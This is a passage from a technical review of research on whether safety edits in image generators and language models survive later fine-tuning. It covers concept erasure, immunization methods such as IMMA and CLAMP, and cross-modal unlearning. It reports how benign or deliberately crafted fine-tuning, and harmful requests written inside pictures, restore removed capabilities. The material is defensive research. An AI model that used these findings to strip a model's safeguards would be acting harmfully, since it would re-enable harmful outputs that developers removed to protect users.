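| LoRA, then LoRA | 3.90% | 20.02% | 0.74% | 5.78% |

The edit made with LoRA was the most effective at first but lost the most effect after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning hardly changed the result in the middle row. SDD, a second erasure method, removes content more aggressively than ESD but also lost more of its effect. Some of its fine-tuned models produced up to 70% unsafe images.

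The team repeated the experiment with pictures from the anime series *Naruto* and with drawings from Danbooru, an anime image site. The Danbooru drawings weakened the erasure most, though they showed no nudity and only some were suggestive. As a control, the team also tested the original model, which had no erasure. It drew exposed body parts in 56.5% of test images, and fine-tuning on the three datasets lowered that to 50.8% on average. So the erased models were recovering something they had learned before the erasure, rather than learning to draw nudity from the new pictures.

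They also recovered it early, with unsafe images becoming common before the model had picked up the new drawing style. This is the opposite of the curvature theory of alignment collapse, in which the first updates barely affect safety and later ones damage it.

LoRA stores each round of training in a separate set of added weights, so Kim and colleagues could examine what each round had learned by subtracting its weights from the original model. Subtracting the safety weights produced nudity from a prompt that didn't ask for it, but subtracting the Pokémon weights reduced nudity, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The Pokémon weights apparently encoded part of the safety edit in reverse.

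Those comparisons rest on sample pictures, but the researchers also measured the effect in another experiment. They fine-tuned on five photos of sneakers, once with the safety weights attached and once without, and then added only the resulting sneaker weights to the original model. With the sneaker weights trained alongside the safety weights, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% with the weights trained without them. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a chat model, where later training moved the weights partly back along the direction of unlearning.

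### Modular LoRA: taking the safety weights off during training

If new weights learn to cancel the safety edit only when that edit is present, a provider can take it off before training and put it back afterward. This is Kim and colleagues' proposal, Modular LoRA. The usual procedure produces a model with weights

W′ = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

where W₀ is the original model, ΔW_safe the safety edit and ΔW_ft the fine-tuning, which the provider trains with the edit in place. The modular version is

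W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft

Here the provider trains ΔW*_ft on the original model alone and adds ΔW_safe only when the fine-tuned model is used. The next table gives the share of images with exposed body parts, averaged over the three fine-tuning datasets. These tests used blunter prompts than some of the others, so the figures can't be compared with the previous table's.

| Erasure method | Setup | Before fine-tuning | After |
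|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All weights | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| ESD | LoRA | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| ESD | Modular LoRA | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| SDD | All weights | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| SDD | LoRA | 3.7% | 29.1% |
| SDD | Modular LoRA | 3.7% | 1.8% |

With Modular LoRA, the models learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The method was less effective at keeping a broader category of harmful images erased. When the original model was prompted for such images, a classifier judged 82.0% of its pictures inappropriate. Erasure with ESD lowered that to 41.4%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 48.7% with Modular LoRA and 66.6% with ordinary LoRA.

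The method takes little compute and gives good results on nudity, but someone has to reattach the safety weights after fine-tuning. That suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers and hosts the results, which is also SafeGrad's setting. It offers little protection for a downloadable model, since a user can leave the safety weights off. The customer also fine-tunes a model that has no safety edit, and the formula doesn't guarantee that two separately trained sets of weights will work together. Kim and colleagues describe the method as an intermediate solution.

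### SPQR: eleven methods under the same fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues concentrated on a few erasure methods. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven, including ESD, UCE and SalUn, under the same benign fine-tuning. Their benchmark is called *SPQR*, for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion v1.5, and two image classifiers classify the pictures as harmful or not.

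The team fine-tuned the erased models in three ways: with LoRA, by changing only the cross-attention layers, and by changing the whole image network. The general training set had about 5,000 captioned everyday photos. Other sets had captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, artistic pictures, or medical scans. The researchers call a person who fine-tunes on such data an "unintentional attacker" because they do the damage without meaning to.

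A developer who monitored only the usual measures of performance might easily miss that damage. After fine-tuning of the whole network, image quality improved for all eleven methods, and the pictures matched their captions at least as well as before.

These are some of the robustness scores after fine-tuning on the general photos. Higher is better.

| Method | Whole network | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
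|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |

RECE, a refinement of UCE, did best overall. AdvUnlearn and STEREO are both designed to withstand adversarial prompts, but they scored poorly after the whole network was retrained on ordinary photos. Withstanding such prompts evidently doesn't make an edit survive further training.

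LoRA did the least damage of any form of fine-tuning, or tied for the least, for seven of the eleven methods. Kim and colleagues saw the worst damage with LoRA, but in their worst case the erasure also used LoRA. LoRA fine-tuning had almost no effect on a model in which ESD had changed the original weights. LoRA also did more damage as its added matrices grew. When Alam and colleagues raised the rank, which sets the size of these matrices, from 4 to 16, UCE's score fell from 0.923 to 0.671.

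Nine of the eleven methods had a worse average score after training on translated captions than after training on English ones. ESD's score fell from 0.684 with English captions to 0.227 with Arabic ones. MACE was an exception, and its score rose from 0.657 to 0.979 with Arabic. The pattern was similar on newer image generators. ESD scored 0.682 and UCE 0.910 on FLUX, which has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion.

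The benchmark leaves out several defenses designed specifically to withstand later fine-tuning. One is ResAlign, a 2025 unlearning method that Alam and colleagues cite. It isn't among the eleven methods tested, so we can't tell from the scores whether it would do better than RECE.

### What a robustness score of 0.149 means

The scores are difficult to turn into actual rates of harm. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

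Robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the harm score after fine-tuning minus the harm score before. If fine-tuning changes nothing, Δ is 0 and robustness is 1/2. Robustness above 0.5 means that the model became *safer*, and only a score below 0.5 means that it lost safety.

To recover Δ from a score, solve the formula for it:

Δ = ln(1 / Robustness − 1)

For FMN's score of 0.149, this gives ln(5.71), or about 1.7. The benchmark's safety formula divides the harm score by 100, so harm appears to be a percentage, and FMN would have produced harmful images 1.7 percentage points more often after fine-tuning. That would be the largest loss among the eleven methods, but it is much smaller than the 12.6-point rise that Kim and colleagues saw with ESD and LoRA. Alam and colleagues call it a collapse of safety, which would be odd for so small a change. RECE's score of 0.980 would mean that harm fell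 by 3.9 points. On this reading, seven of the eleven methods became safer when the whole network was fine-tuned on everyday photos.

If the safety and robustness scores use the same test prompts, some of the robustness scores are impossible under this formula, and the researchers must have computed them another way. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 means that 0.2% of its images were harmful before fine-tuning. Its robustness score of 0.726 would require that rate to fall by almost a full percentage point, which would put it below zero. The LoRA score of 1.000 would require a fall of more than seven points. Measuring harm as a fraction between 0 and 1 doesn't resolve this, because robustness could then only lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

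The appendix doesn't report harm rates from before and after fine-tuning, which would settle the matter, but it does report a small experiment in which the researchers repeated the erasure after fine-tuning. RECE regained 86% of its original level of safety, ESD 81% and FMN 60%. RECE and ESD would have had no safety to regain if fine-tuning had made them safer, as their scores imply. The scores may still rank the methods roughly correctly, since RECE did best and FMN worst in both tests, but we can't tell from them how much safety a method lost.

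The overall SPQR score also needs careful reading because it is a harmonic mean of four parts, which gives the most weight to the lowest one. ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.572 overall in one version of the paper and 0.872 in another. Its safety, quality and robustness scores are identical in both, but its prompt-adherence score is 0.294 in the first and 0.980 in the second.

### Projected Gradient Unlearning: from classifiers to image generators

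Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) began as a way to make an image classifier forget some of its training data without harming what it knew about the rest. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They apply it after another method, such as ESD, has erased a concept, and aim to stop later fine-tuning from bringing that concept back.

The method first has the model process captions for things it should still be able to draw, which the researchers call retain concepts. At each layer, it records the signals r that these captions produce and adds up

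C = sum of rᵀr

The main eigenvectors of C are the directions in which the signals vary most. PGU keeps enough of them to account for a share γ of the total variation and puts them in a matrix M. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, and at each step removes the part of the gradient g that lies in those directions:

g′ = g − gMMᵀ

If a layer has two inputs and the retain concepts use only the first, PGU changes a gradient of (3, −1) to (0, −1). The layer's response to the retain concepts stays the same because training doesn't change the weight they depend on.

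This part of the method carried over from classifiers unchanged, but three others had to change. Image generators have no labels for a classifier's loss to compare, so Aladawi and colleagues continued with ESD's loss for models that ESD had edited and used the ordinary noise-prediction loss for others. They measured the signals throughout the image network as it removed noise. They also lowered the default γ to 0.7. Classifiers work best with 0.9 to 0.95, but parts of an image generator share so many features that those values blocked too much.

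To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned each model in ten stages on pictures of other subjects, starting with those closest in meaning to the erased concept. They counted the concept as revived once an image classifier recognized it in at least 30% of the model's pictures and those pictures matched the caption about as well as the original model's did. The table also includes Meta-Unlearning, a competing method that simulates later fine-tuning while it erases and makes related harmless concepts deteriorate if the erased one starts to return. The percentages are the classifier's highest recognition rates.

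| Erased with ESD-U | No further defense | PGU | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Revived at stage 6 (71.4%) | Not revived (28.6%) | Revived at stage 7 (35.2%) |
| Golf balls | Revived at stage 1 (75.0%) | Revived at stage 4 (40.0%) | Not revived (22.5%) |

PGU takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning. Aladawi and colleagues think PGU works better for styles and Meta-Unlearning for objects. They suggest that a style is spread over many layers and can return by many routes, which PGU blocks together, while an object has fewer routes, which Meta-Unlearning can guard against in advance. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one style and one object.

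The choice of retain concepts also mattered. Objects that look like golf balls (pearls, marbles, eggs) worked better for keeping golf balls from returning than objects in the same category (tennis balls, basketballs). With the same-category objects, golf balls returned at stage 2.

PGU doesn't guarantee that its erasure will survive later fine-tuning, although the researchers write that it does. The projection applies only to PGU's own 100 training steps and doesn't limit the gradients of whoever fine-tunes the model next, whereas SafeGrad corrects the customer's gradients during training. PGU guarantees only that it won't itself disturb the retain concepts, the same guarantee it gave for classifiers. Experiments have to show whether the erasure lasts, and the erased golf-ball concept did return after fine-tuning.

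The evidence for the Van Gogh result is also weaker than it looks in the table. The recognition rate of 28.6% is just under the 30% threshold. The style revived at stage 8 when γ was 0.3 or 0.9, and the researchers found the better settings using the same test they report. In models edited with ESD, PGU's extra steps continue ESD's own training, so some of the benefit may come from erasing for longer. The comparison of γ values doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include a run with the extra training but no projection.

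PGU didn't help in several other cases. After ESD-X erased golf balls, they returned at stage 4 with or without PGU. UCE had failed to erase golf balls in the first place, and PGU didn't fix that. In four of the eight combinations of method and concept, the erasure lasted through all ten stages without any extra defense. Receler, which adds small erasing modules to the network, kept both concepts from returning.

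### DiMUM: teaching the model something else

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the return of erased concepts after training on unrelated pictures to the losses that most erasure methods use. One part of the loss erases the concept by pushing the weights away from the original model, and the other preserves everything else by holding them close to it. The erasing part never reaches a minimum, so the model ends up in an unstable position near its old weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures keeps only the pull toward the original model, so the weights move back.

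This could also explain why Modular LoRA works. Its fine-tuning starts from the original model, which is already close to a minimum, so the new weights have no erasure to reverse. Neither team tested this connection.

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, DiMUM, gives the model something definite to learn in place of the erased concept. It pairs captions from the forget set with pictures from the retain set, and trains on these pairs with the ordinary noise-prediction loss:

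L_DiMUM = L(retain set) + β L(forget captions with retain pictures)

In the main art-style test, a request for Van Gogh's style produces an abstract painting. Both parts of the loss have the same form as the model's original training loss, so the weights can settle at a new minimum, and further training on the retain set should change them little.

The researchers compared DiMUM with five other methods on a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained on 50 art styles. They used each method to erase Van Gogh's style, then trained the resulting models further on pictures in other styles. The figures below show the share of "Van Gogh" requests that again produced images in his style, grouped by how long the erasure lasted.

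| Method | After 1,000 steps of erasure | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% |

DiMUM did better than SalUn with equally long training and kept image quality slightly higher. But SalUn improved quickly with more training, and after 5,000 steps only 9% of its pictures were Van Goghs. Since longer training helped so much even with the wrong loss, the length of the erasure clearly matters as well as the shape of the loss, which is another reason to control for PGU's extra steps.

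The results were similar for a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Yuan and colleagues erased one class at a time and then trained on the other nine. At its peak, the erased class appeared in 19% to 81% of pictures from models edited with SalUn, depending on the class, and in 3% to 25% from those edited with DiMUM. Cats returned most often with both methods. A third method, Sfront, directly raises the loss on the forget set, much like the reverse training that wrecks chat models. It left one model unable to draw recognizable pictures after about 2,000 steps, but further training still brought back the erased class almost completely, so damage to a model's abilities doesn't show that the erasure will last.

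DiMUM is a strong form of behavior removal, but it moves the model away from the standard for data removal, which is a model retrained without the data. A model retrained without Van Gogh's paintings wouldn't produce abstract art when prompted with his name. This may not matter to a company that wants to stop imitations of a living artist, but one that has to erase a person's data would need a different kind of evidence.

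ESD's results also vary with the test. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 steps of erasure, Van Gogh's style returned in every picture. In Aladawi and colleagues' ten-stage experiment, it returned only at stage 6 with ESD-U and never with ESD-X. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different pictures for the later training. It is therefore risky to choose a method from a single comparison, as the reversal of NPO and RMU between two chat models also shows.

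### When deletions undo earlier deletions

Erased material can return even if nobody fine-tunes the model for a new purpose. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, studied requests to delete single photos, which is closer to data removal than to a safety edit. They deleted 300 photos one after another from a model that generates faces, as a company would if requests kept arriving. A photo counted as forgotten if the model could no longer produce a close copy of it. They checked each photo right after its deletion and again after all 300 deletions.

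With EraseDiff, 54% of the photos that had passed the first check had returned by the end, though the model never trained on them again. The share was 50% for ReTrack and 8% for SISS, the most durable of the five existing methods. It grew with the number of deletion requests. After 50 deletions, it was only 12% for EraseDiff and 2% for ReTrack.

The researchers suspected that the model could still predict the noise in pictures very similar to the deleted one. For each deleted photo, they searched slightly altered copies for the one whose noise the model predicted best. The more this search improved the prediction, the more likely the photo was to return later. Given one photo that returned and one that didn't, this measure ranked them correctly 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

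Their method, LASTING, uses the same search during deletion. At each training step, it finds the altered copy that the model handles best and makes the model forget that copy instead of the original photo. Combined with SISS, it reduced the share of photos that returned after 300 deletions from 7.9% to 3.1%, with only slightly lower image quality. At 50 deletions, no photos came back.

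## Can one method make any kind of model resist harmful fine-tuning?

No immunization method yet reliably makes all kinds of models resist harmful fine-tuning. Immunization, which means hardening a model before release, is the clearest attempt at a defense that doesn't depend on the domain, because the idea isn't specific to words or pictures. One method, CLAMP, uses the same procedure on image generators, image classifiers and language models. But in a November 2026 evaluation, four methods protected all three kinds of model much less when the fine-tuning differed from what the developer had simulated.

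Immunization has to work even when someone deliberately trains the model on the concept itself. That is a harder test than most of the concept erasure experiments so far, in which training on harmless pictures accidentally brought an erased concept back.

### IMMA: training against a simulated fine-tuner

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, immunized Stable Diffusion by solving two optimization problems, one inside the other:

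max over θ of L(θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimizes L(θ, φ)

L is the fine-tuning loss on pictures of a forbidden concept, θ is the weights that the developer will release, and φ is the weights that a fine-tuner will change. In the inner problem, a simulated fine-tuner changes φ to make L as low as possible. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts θ so that L stays high anyway. This is a min-max problem, and most later immunization methods have the same form.

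Running a complete fine-tuning for every adjustment would take too much computation, so IMMA simulates one gradient step of fine-tuning per round and carries the progress over to the next. The developer changes only the cross-attention layers. The simulation matters because when Zheng and Yeh left it out and only raised the loss, the model produced poor pictures even after fine-tuning on an unrelated object.

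In the main test of IMMA, ESD had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or gas pumps, from each of ten models. Three passes of LoRA training on pictures of the erased object raised the average share of recognizable pictures from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, the share rose only to 2.2%. But IMMA also sharply reduced the share of recognizable pictures for the nine objects that each model was supposed to keep, from 70.6% to 49.3%.

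Zheng and Yeh also introduced the similarity gap ratio (SGR), which later studies extended to other kinds of model:

SGR = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is how well an ordinary model performs the harmful task after fine-tuning, and U₁ is how well the immunized model performs it after the same fine-tuning. If the ordinary model's pictures score 0.60 for similarity to an artist's work and the immunized model's score 0.45, the SGR is 25. A score of zero means no protection, and a negative score means that the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the ordinary one.

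IMMA's protection depended on the fine-tuning method. When the task was to learn a new object from a few photos, the average SGR on one similarity measure was 37 against Textual Inversion, which learns only a new word for the object. The average was 12 against DreamBooth, which changes the model's own weights, and two of the ten objects had negative scores. However, sample pictures suggested that a model immunized against either technique also resisted the other.

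### Making the harmful task slow to learn

IMMA came with no theory of when immunization is possible. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, supplied one for linear models. It rests on the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

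When κ is large, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor. A gradient step has to be short enough for the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a step size of 1/σ_max, each step multiplies the error in the flattest direction by (1 − 1/κ). After 50 steps, the share of that error still left is

- 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, when κ = 10
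- 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, when κ = 1000.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if its condition number is much higher than the raw data's for the harmful task and no higher than the raw data's for the useful task, and if it performs the useful task about as well as before. Their training method adds a term to the loss for each condition number. The theory covers a fine-tuner who freezes the network and trains only a new final layer, but the method also worked on deeper image classifiers that the theory doesn't cover.

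The analysis also shows when immunization can't work. Both tasks use the same network, so the developer can't adjust their condition numbers independently. If the harmful and useful data vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no choice of weights makes the harmful task slow to learn while keeping the useful one fast. For example, a developer might want a model to learn to identify vehicles for traffic counts but not for following individual drivers. The pictures for both tasks would be nearly the same, so immunization could hardly slow one without slowing the other. The proof is for linear models, but a better algorithm wouldn't remove the obstacle, because it comes from the data.

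Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number isn't enough by itself. The convergence result behind the method is an upper bound on the remaining error, and a bound that falls slowly doesn't prove that learning is slow. Suppose a model has two weights, each off by 1, with curvatures of 1000 and 1, so the condition number κ is 1000. The loss is ½(1000 + 1) = 500.5. One gradient step corrects the first weight completely and leaves 99.9% of the error in the second. The loss drops to about 0.5, so the model has learned nearly everything in a single step despite its high condition number.

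Nguyen and colleagues therefore also try to make the harmful loss flat around the released weights. During immunization, their method, BECON, takes a small trial step toward the harmful task and penalizes any fall in the harmful loss, which keeps the gradient of that loss small. BECON also raises the condition number, which it estimates because the full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. These two aims partly conflict, because BECON estimates the largest curvature from the size of harmful gradients on small groups of examples, and it tries to increase that size while keeping the overall harmful gradient small. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON makes language models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning. Their theory still assumes a single bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, neither of which matches how language models are usually fine-tuned.

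It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* notes that raising the condition number doesn't guarantee lasting immunization and proposes shaping the loss so that harmful fine-tuning gets stuck at a poor solution.

### GIFT: borrowing from language models

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, took a technique from language models and used it in an image generator. They argue that raising the loss on harmful pictures spoils the model's output but can leave information about the concept in its inner layers, where later training can find it. So they added representation noising, the idea behind RepNoise:

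L_immunize = −L_harmful + β L_noise

GIFT alternates ordinary training on safe pictures with training on harmful ones, which uses two terms. The first term raises the ordinary loss on the harmful pictures. The second pushes each layer's activations for those pictures toward random noise with the same mean and variance. GIFT doesn't simulate any particular fine-tuning method, so it should depend less than IMMA on correctly guessing which method will be used.

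The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 20 Van Gogh-style pictures. When the style had only been erased with ESD, it returned by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce its training pictures, but it still didn't generate a cat in Van Gogh's style when prompted. A model immunized with IMMA produced only noise, but it was also much worse at learning harmless subjects. GIFT preserved more of that ability but gave somewhat weaker protection.

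In sample pictures, GIFT also resisted fine-tuning with LoRA. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless caption seemed to strengthen its resistance to relearning nudity. This is surprising because harmless training often weakened the erasures in earlier experiments, and Abdalla and colleagues don't explain it. Their results show that a defense containing RepNoise's idea can work in an image generator, but the main experiments test both terms of the loss together, so it isn't clear how much the term borrowed from RepNoise contributes.

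### CLAMP: one procedure for three kinds of model

Most of these methods prepare for a short fine-tuning, while a real one can run for thousands of steps. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, designed CLAMP to limit the whole run. They try to make harmful training contractive, which means that each update is smaller than the one before. If every update is at most c times as long as the previous one, with c below 1, and the last simulated update has length u, then all the updates from that point on cover a total distance of at most

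u + cu + c²u + … = u / (1 − c)

With u = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the weights can move at most 0.1, however long training lasts. With c = 0.99, the limit is 1. CLAMP uses this distance to calculate a limit on how far the harmful loss can fall, and trains the released weights to make that limit small.

Shrinking updates don't protect a model by themselves, because updates also shrink as successful training nears its goal. Harmful fine-tuning has to stall while the harmful loss is still high, so CLAMP has another term that keeps the loss high at the start. The value of c also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, which the developer has to assume. The bound therefore applies only to fine-tuning that resembles the simulation and stays near the released weights.

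The method can run on such different models because its formulas need only a loss and a gradient. Sarker and colleagues report that it withstands long fine-tuning in all three settings. The table gives their results, taken from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. Scores are SGRs for image models and failure rates on the harmful task for language models. Higher is better in every row.

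| Model and task | CLAMP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, car models | 26.4 | 3.4 (condition number) |
| Classifier, photos by country | 15.6 | 9.5 (condition number) |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 26.7 | 4.6 (IMMA) |
| Mistral 7B | 31.8 | 29.5 (Booster) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4 | 25.4 (Booster) |

CLAMP clearly leads on image models, but on language models it is only one or two points ahead of Booster, a defense made for language models. Taken literally, the failure rates also mean that about seven in ten harmful attempts still succeeded.

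CLAMP's protection of image models lasted well. Between 10 and 50 passes through the car pictures, its SGR fell from 29.4 to 24.5, while the condition-number method's fell from 7.9 to 1.6. The condition-number method gave the classifier some protection but did not protect Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where it scored −2.0 early in the fine-tuning and −5.8 later. This directly tests whether a defense transfers between kinds of model, although the team that ran the test was also promoting a competing method.

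### When the fine-tuning differs from the simulation

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLAMP, IMMA, the condition-number method and MIMA, Zheng and Yeh's later method for immunizing against several concepts at once. Li, Wang and colleagues are not the team that tested Antidote against backdoors. The study shares an author with the CLAMP paper, so it isn't purely the work of a rival group.

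The team first repeated the fine-tuning that each method's inventors had used. They then changed the harmful data, the training settings or the form of the starting weights, but kept the harmful task the same. The next table gives the SGR for image generators, averaged over four groups of artists for MIMA and over five artists' styles for the other two methods. The change of data was also narrower for MIMA.

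| Method | Original fine-tuning | Different data | Different settings | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | not tested |

Each change removed about half of the protection or more. The ordinary models' results barely changed with the new settings and starting weights, so the scores fell mainly because the immunized models learned the styles better. The losses varied by artist. With different data, CLAMP's score fell from 37.2 to 31.9 points for Kelly McKernan, but from 21.5 to 6.4 for Kilian Eng.

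CLAMP's lead over IMMA was also smaller here than in its inventors' tests. CLAMP's SGR was about 30 and IMMA's about 20, compared with 27 and 5 in those tests. An SGR is a rough summary because it averages results from three similarity measures. For IMMA and Van Gogh under the original fine-tuning, those results were 4, 21 and 28.

For **image classifiers**, the harmful tasks were recognizing car models, dishes, flowers and vehicles in photos from the internet. These are harmless stand-ins for tasks a developer might want to block. Changing the data lowered the condition-number method's SGR from 21.0 to −2.3 on car models and from 5.6 to −1.4 on flowers, but only from 35.6 to 26.6 on the internet vehicle photos. CLAMP's score fell from 38.1 to 17.0 on car models and from 20.6 to 4.8 on flowers.

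Some of this protection was slight even under the original fine-tuning. The classifier immunized with the condition-number method still identified 71% of flowers correctly, compared with 75% for an ordinary classifier.

Developers often have no collection of the harmful material, so Li and colleagues also tested the condition-number method with substitute data. They immunized classifiers on computer-generated pictures and then fine-tuned them on real ones. The SGR for car models was 6.7, compared with 21.0 after immunization on real pictures, and for flowers it fell below zero. The GIFT paper also lists the need for representative harmful data as a limitation.

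The team tested only CLAMP on language models, using three with roughly two billion weights each. After the original fine-tuning, the immunized models gave harmful answers to 0.6% to 4.8% of new harmful requests. After fine-tuning on data built to get past the defense, that rose to between 60% and 82%. For one model, the SGR fell from 79.6 to −3.6.

The score of 79.6 makes CLAMP look stronger than it is because the test was weak. The score implies that the original fine-tuning led even the ordinary model to give harmful answers to only about 6% of requests, which CLAMP reduced to about 1%. The more effective data harmed the ordinary model about as much as the immunized one, so CLAMP made almost no difference when protection was most needed.

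These figures show the same weakness in all three domains. The team made different changes in each domain and measured different things, so we can't tell from the figures which kind of model is hardest to immunize.

### Would a better simulation help?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which the methods train a model to resist only one particular kind of fine-tuning. If so, it might help to simulate more kinds of fine-tuning or choose them better, and the team tried both.

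Immunizing a model with IMMA using five versions of the captions instead of one made almost no difference. When the fine-tuner's captions differed from all five, the average SGR was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the original method. The five versions were very similar, so the test covered only a narrow range of captions.

The other result is harder to explain by overfitting. The team changed the training settings, then immunized the models again using those settings in the simulation. IMMA's average SGR was 6.0, compared with 6.8 without the second immunization, and CLAMP's was 14.7, compared with 20.6. Protection didn't recover even though the simulation now matched this part of the fine-tuning, so at least some of the loss seems to occur because the fine-tuning itself is harder to resist.

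Simulating a wider range of fine-tuning might still work better. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an unlearning method for image generators that simulates a range of datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. Li and colleagues didn't test it, and doing so under their conditions would show whether more variety helps.

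### Is it enough to raise the cost?

A defense that a determined person can get around may still be useful if it stops people with little skill, time or money. Someone who follows a standard tutorial may fine-tune in much the way the developer simulated, so the original results are relevant to them. The condition-number theory describes how much a defense slows fine-tuning. In the earlier example, reducing the slowest error to 0.5% takes 50 steps when κ = 10 and about 5,300 when κ = 1000.

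Whether such an increase matters depends on how much the attack cost originally. Qi's team removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents, so an attack a hundred times as expensive would still cost under $20. GIFT delayed the Van Gogh style from step 100 to about step 600, which is a real increase but a small one in absolute terms.

SGR can't settle the question because it compares models after the same amount of training and doesn't measure how much more training the immunized one would need. A better test would set a level of harmful ability and measure how much data, computing and expert time, and how many failed attempts, it takes to bring the immunized and the ordinary model to that level. The fine-tuner would have to be free to search for good settings, as in TamperBench. The comparison should also include lost performance for honest users, since IMMA lowered accuracy on other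 objects by about 21 percentage points.

Even making harmful fine-tuning much harder might not reduce harm much if an undefended version of the same model is still available for download, since the fine-tuner would only have to switch to it. One person who succeeds can also publish the resulting weights, so nobody else has to repeat the work. This is a particular problem when a company releases a powerful language model for anyone to fine-tune, which is the scenario behind *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, an early proposal of formal conditions for a successful defense.

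The argument from cost is more convincing when a provider runs the fine-tuning. The provider chooses the settings and starting weights, so customers can depart from the simulated fine-tuning only through their data, and the provider can notice repeated attempts. But the provider can also correct gradients during training, as SafeGrad does, or repair the model afterwards. Immunization would be justified there only if an experiment showed that it adds protection beyond those defenses.

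## If a model is made safe for one kind of input, is it safe for others?

Making a model safe for one kind of input does not reliably make it safe for others. Protection for typed requests often extends partly to pictures or speech, but how far depends on how the model joins its parts and on the exact form of the input. In one experiment, three vision-language models that had unlearned harmful text also refused nearly all harmful requests written inside pictures. When the researchers varied the style of the pictures, the same models failed to refuse more than half of the requests.

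### How pictures reach a language model

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, v, that describes it. A connecting layer converts v into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on the typed words and the converted patches together. In the simplest design, the connecting layer is a small network

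h = W₂ f(W₁v)

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each h enters the language model as if it were a word.

Safety training on text may not cover pictures, although there is good reason to expect it to, since the same language model writes every answer. The model converts each picture into a vector, h, which doesn't have to resemble the vector for any real word. According to research reviewed in *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026), this conversion can put pictures outside the region of internal states where refusals learned from text activate. A model may then understand a harmful picture and still not refuse.

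### Unlearning with text or with pictures

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested both directions. They compared three models with similar language models but different connecting layers:

- LLaVA-1.5 uses the small network above and places the converted patches next to the typed words.
- InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 lists of numbers before the language model receives it.
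- IDEFICS has extra attention layers throughout the language model, which draw on the picture again and again as the model works.

The unlearning loss had three terms:

ℓ = −0.5 CE(x_h, y_h) + CE(x_h, y_r) + D_KL(P₀(· | x_n) ‖ P(· | x_n))

CE (cross-entropy) is low when the model is likely to give a particular answer. The first term makes the harmful answer y_h to a harmful request x_h less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal y_r more likely. The third keeps the model's predictions P on harmless inputs x_n close to the original predictions P₀. This is behavior removal, and much of it is ordinary refusal training. The researchers used LoRA and changed only the language model.

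The text forget set contained 1,500 harmful requests with answers. The researchers tested the resulting models on 500 pictures from FigStep, a collection of images with harmful requests written in them. The picture forget set contained 1,500 attacks that combine an image with text, and the researchers tested those models on 72 typed requests on the same subjects. They counted answers that contained none of 28 common refusal phrases, and separately used Llama Guard to flag unsafe answers.

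Unlearning with text carried over to the FigStep pictures in all three models, with attack success below 5% on both measures. Unlearning with pictures carried over less well to typed requests:

| Model | No refusal phrase, before | After | Flagged as unsafe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% | 40.3% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
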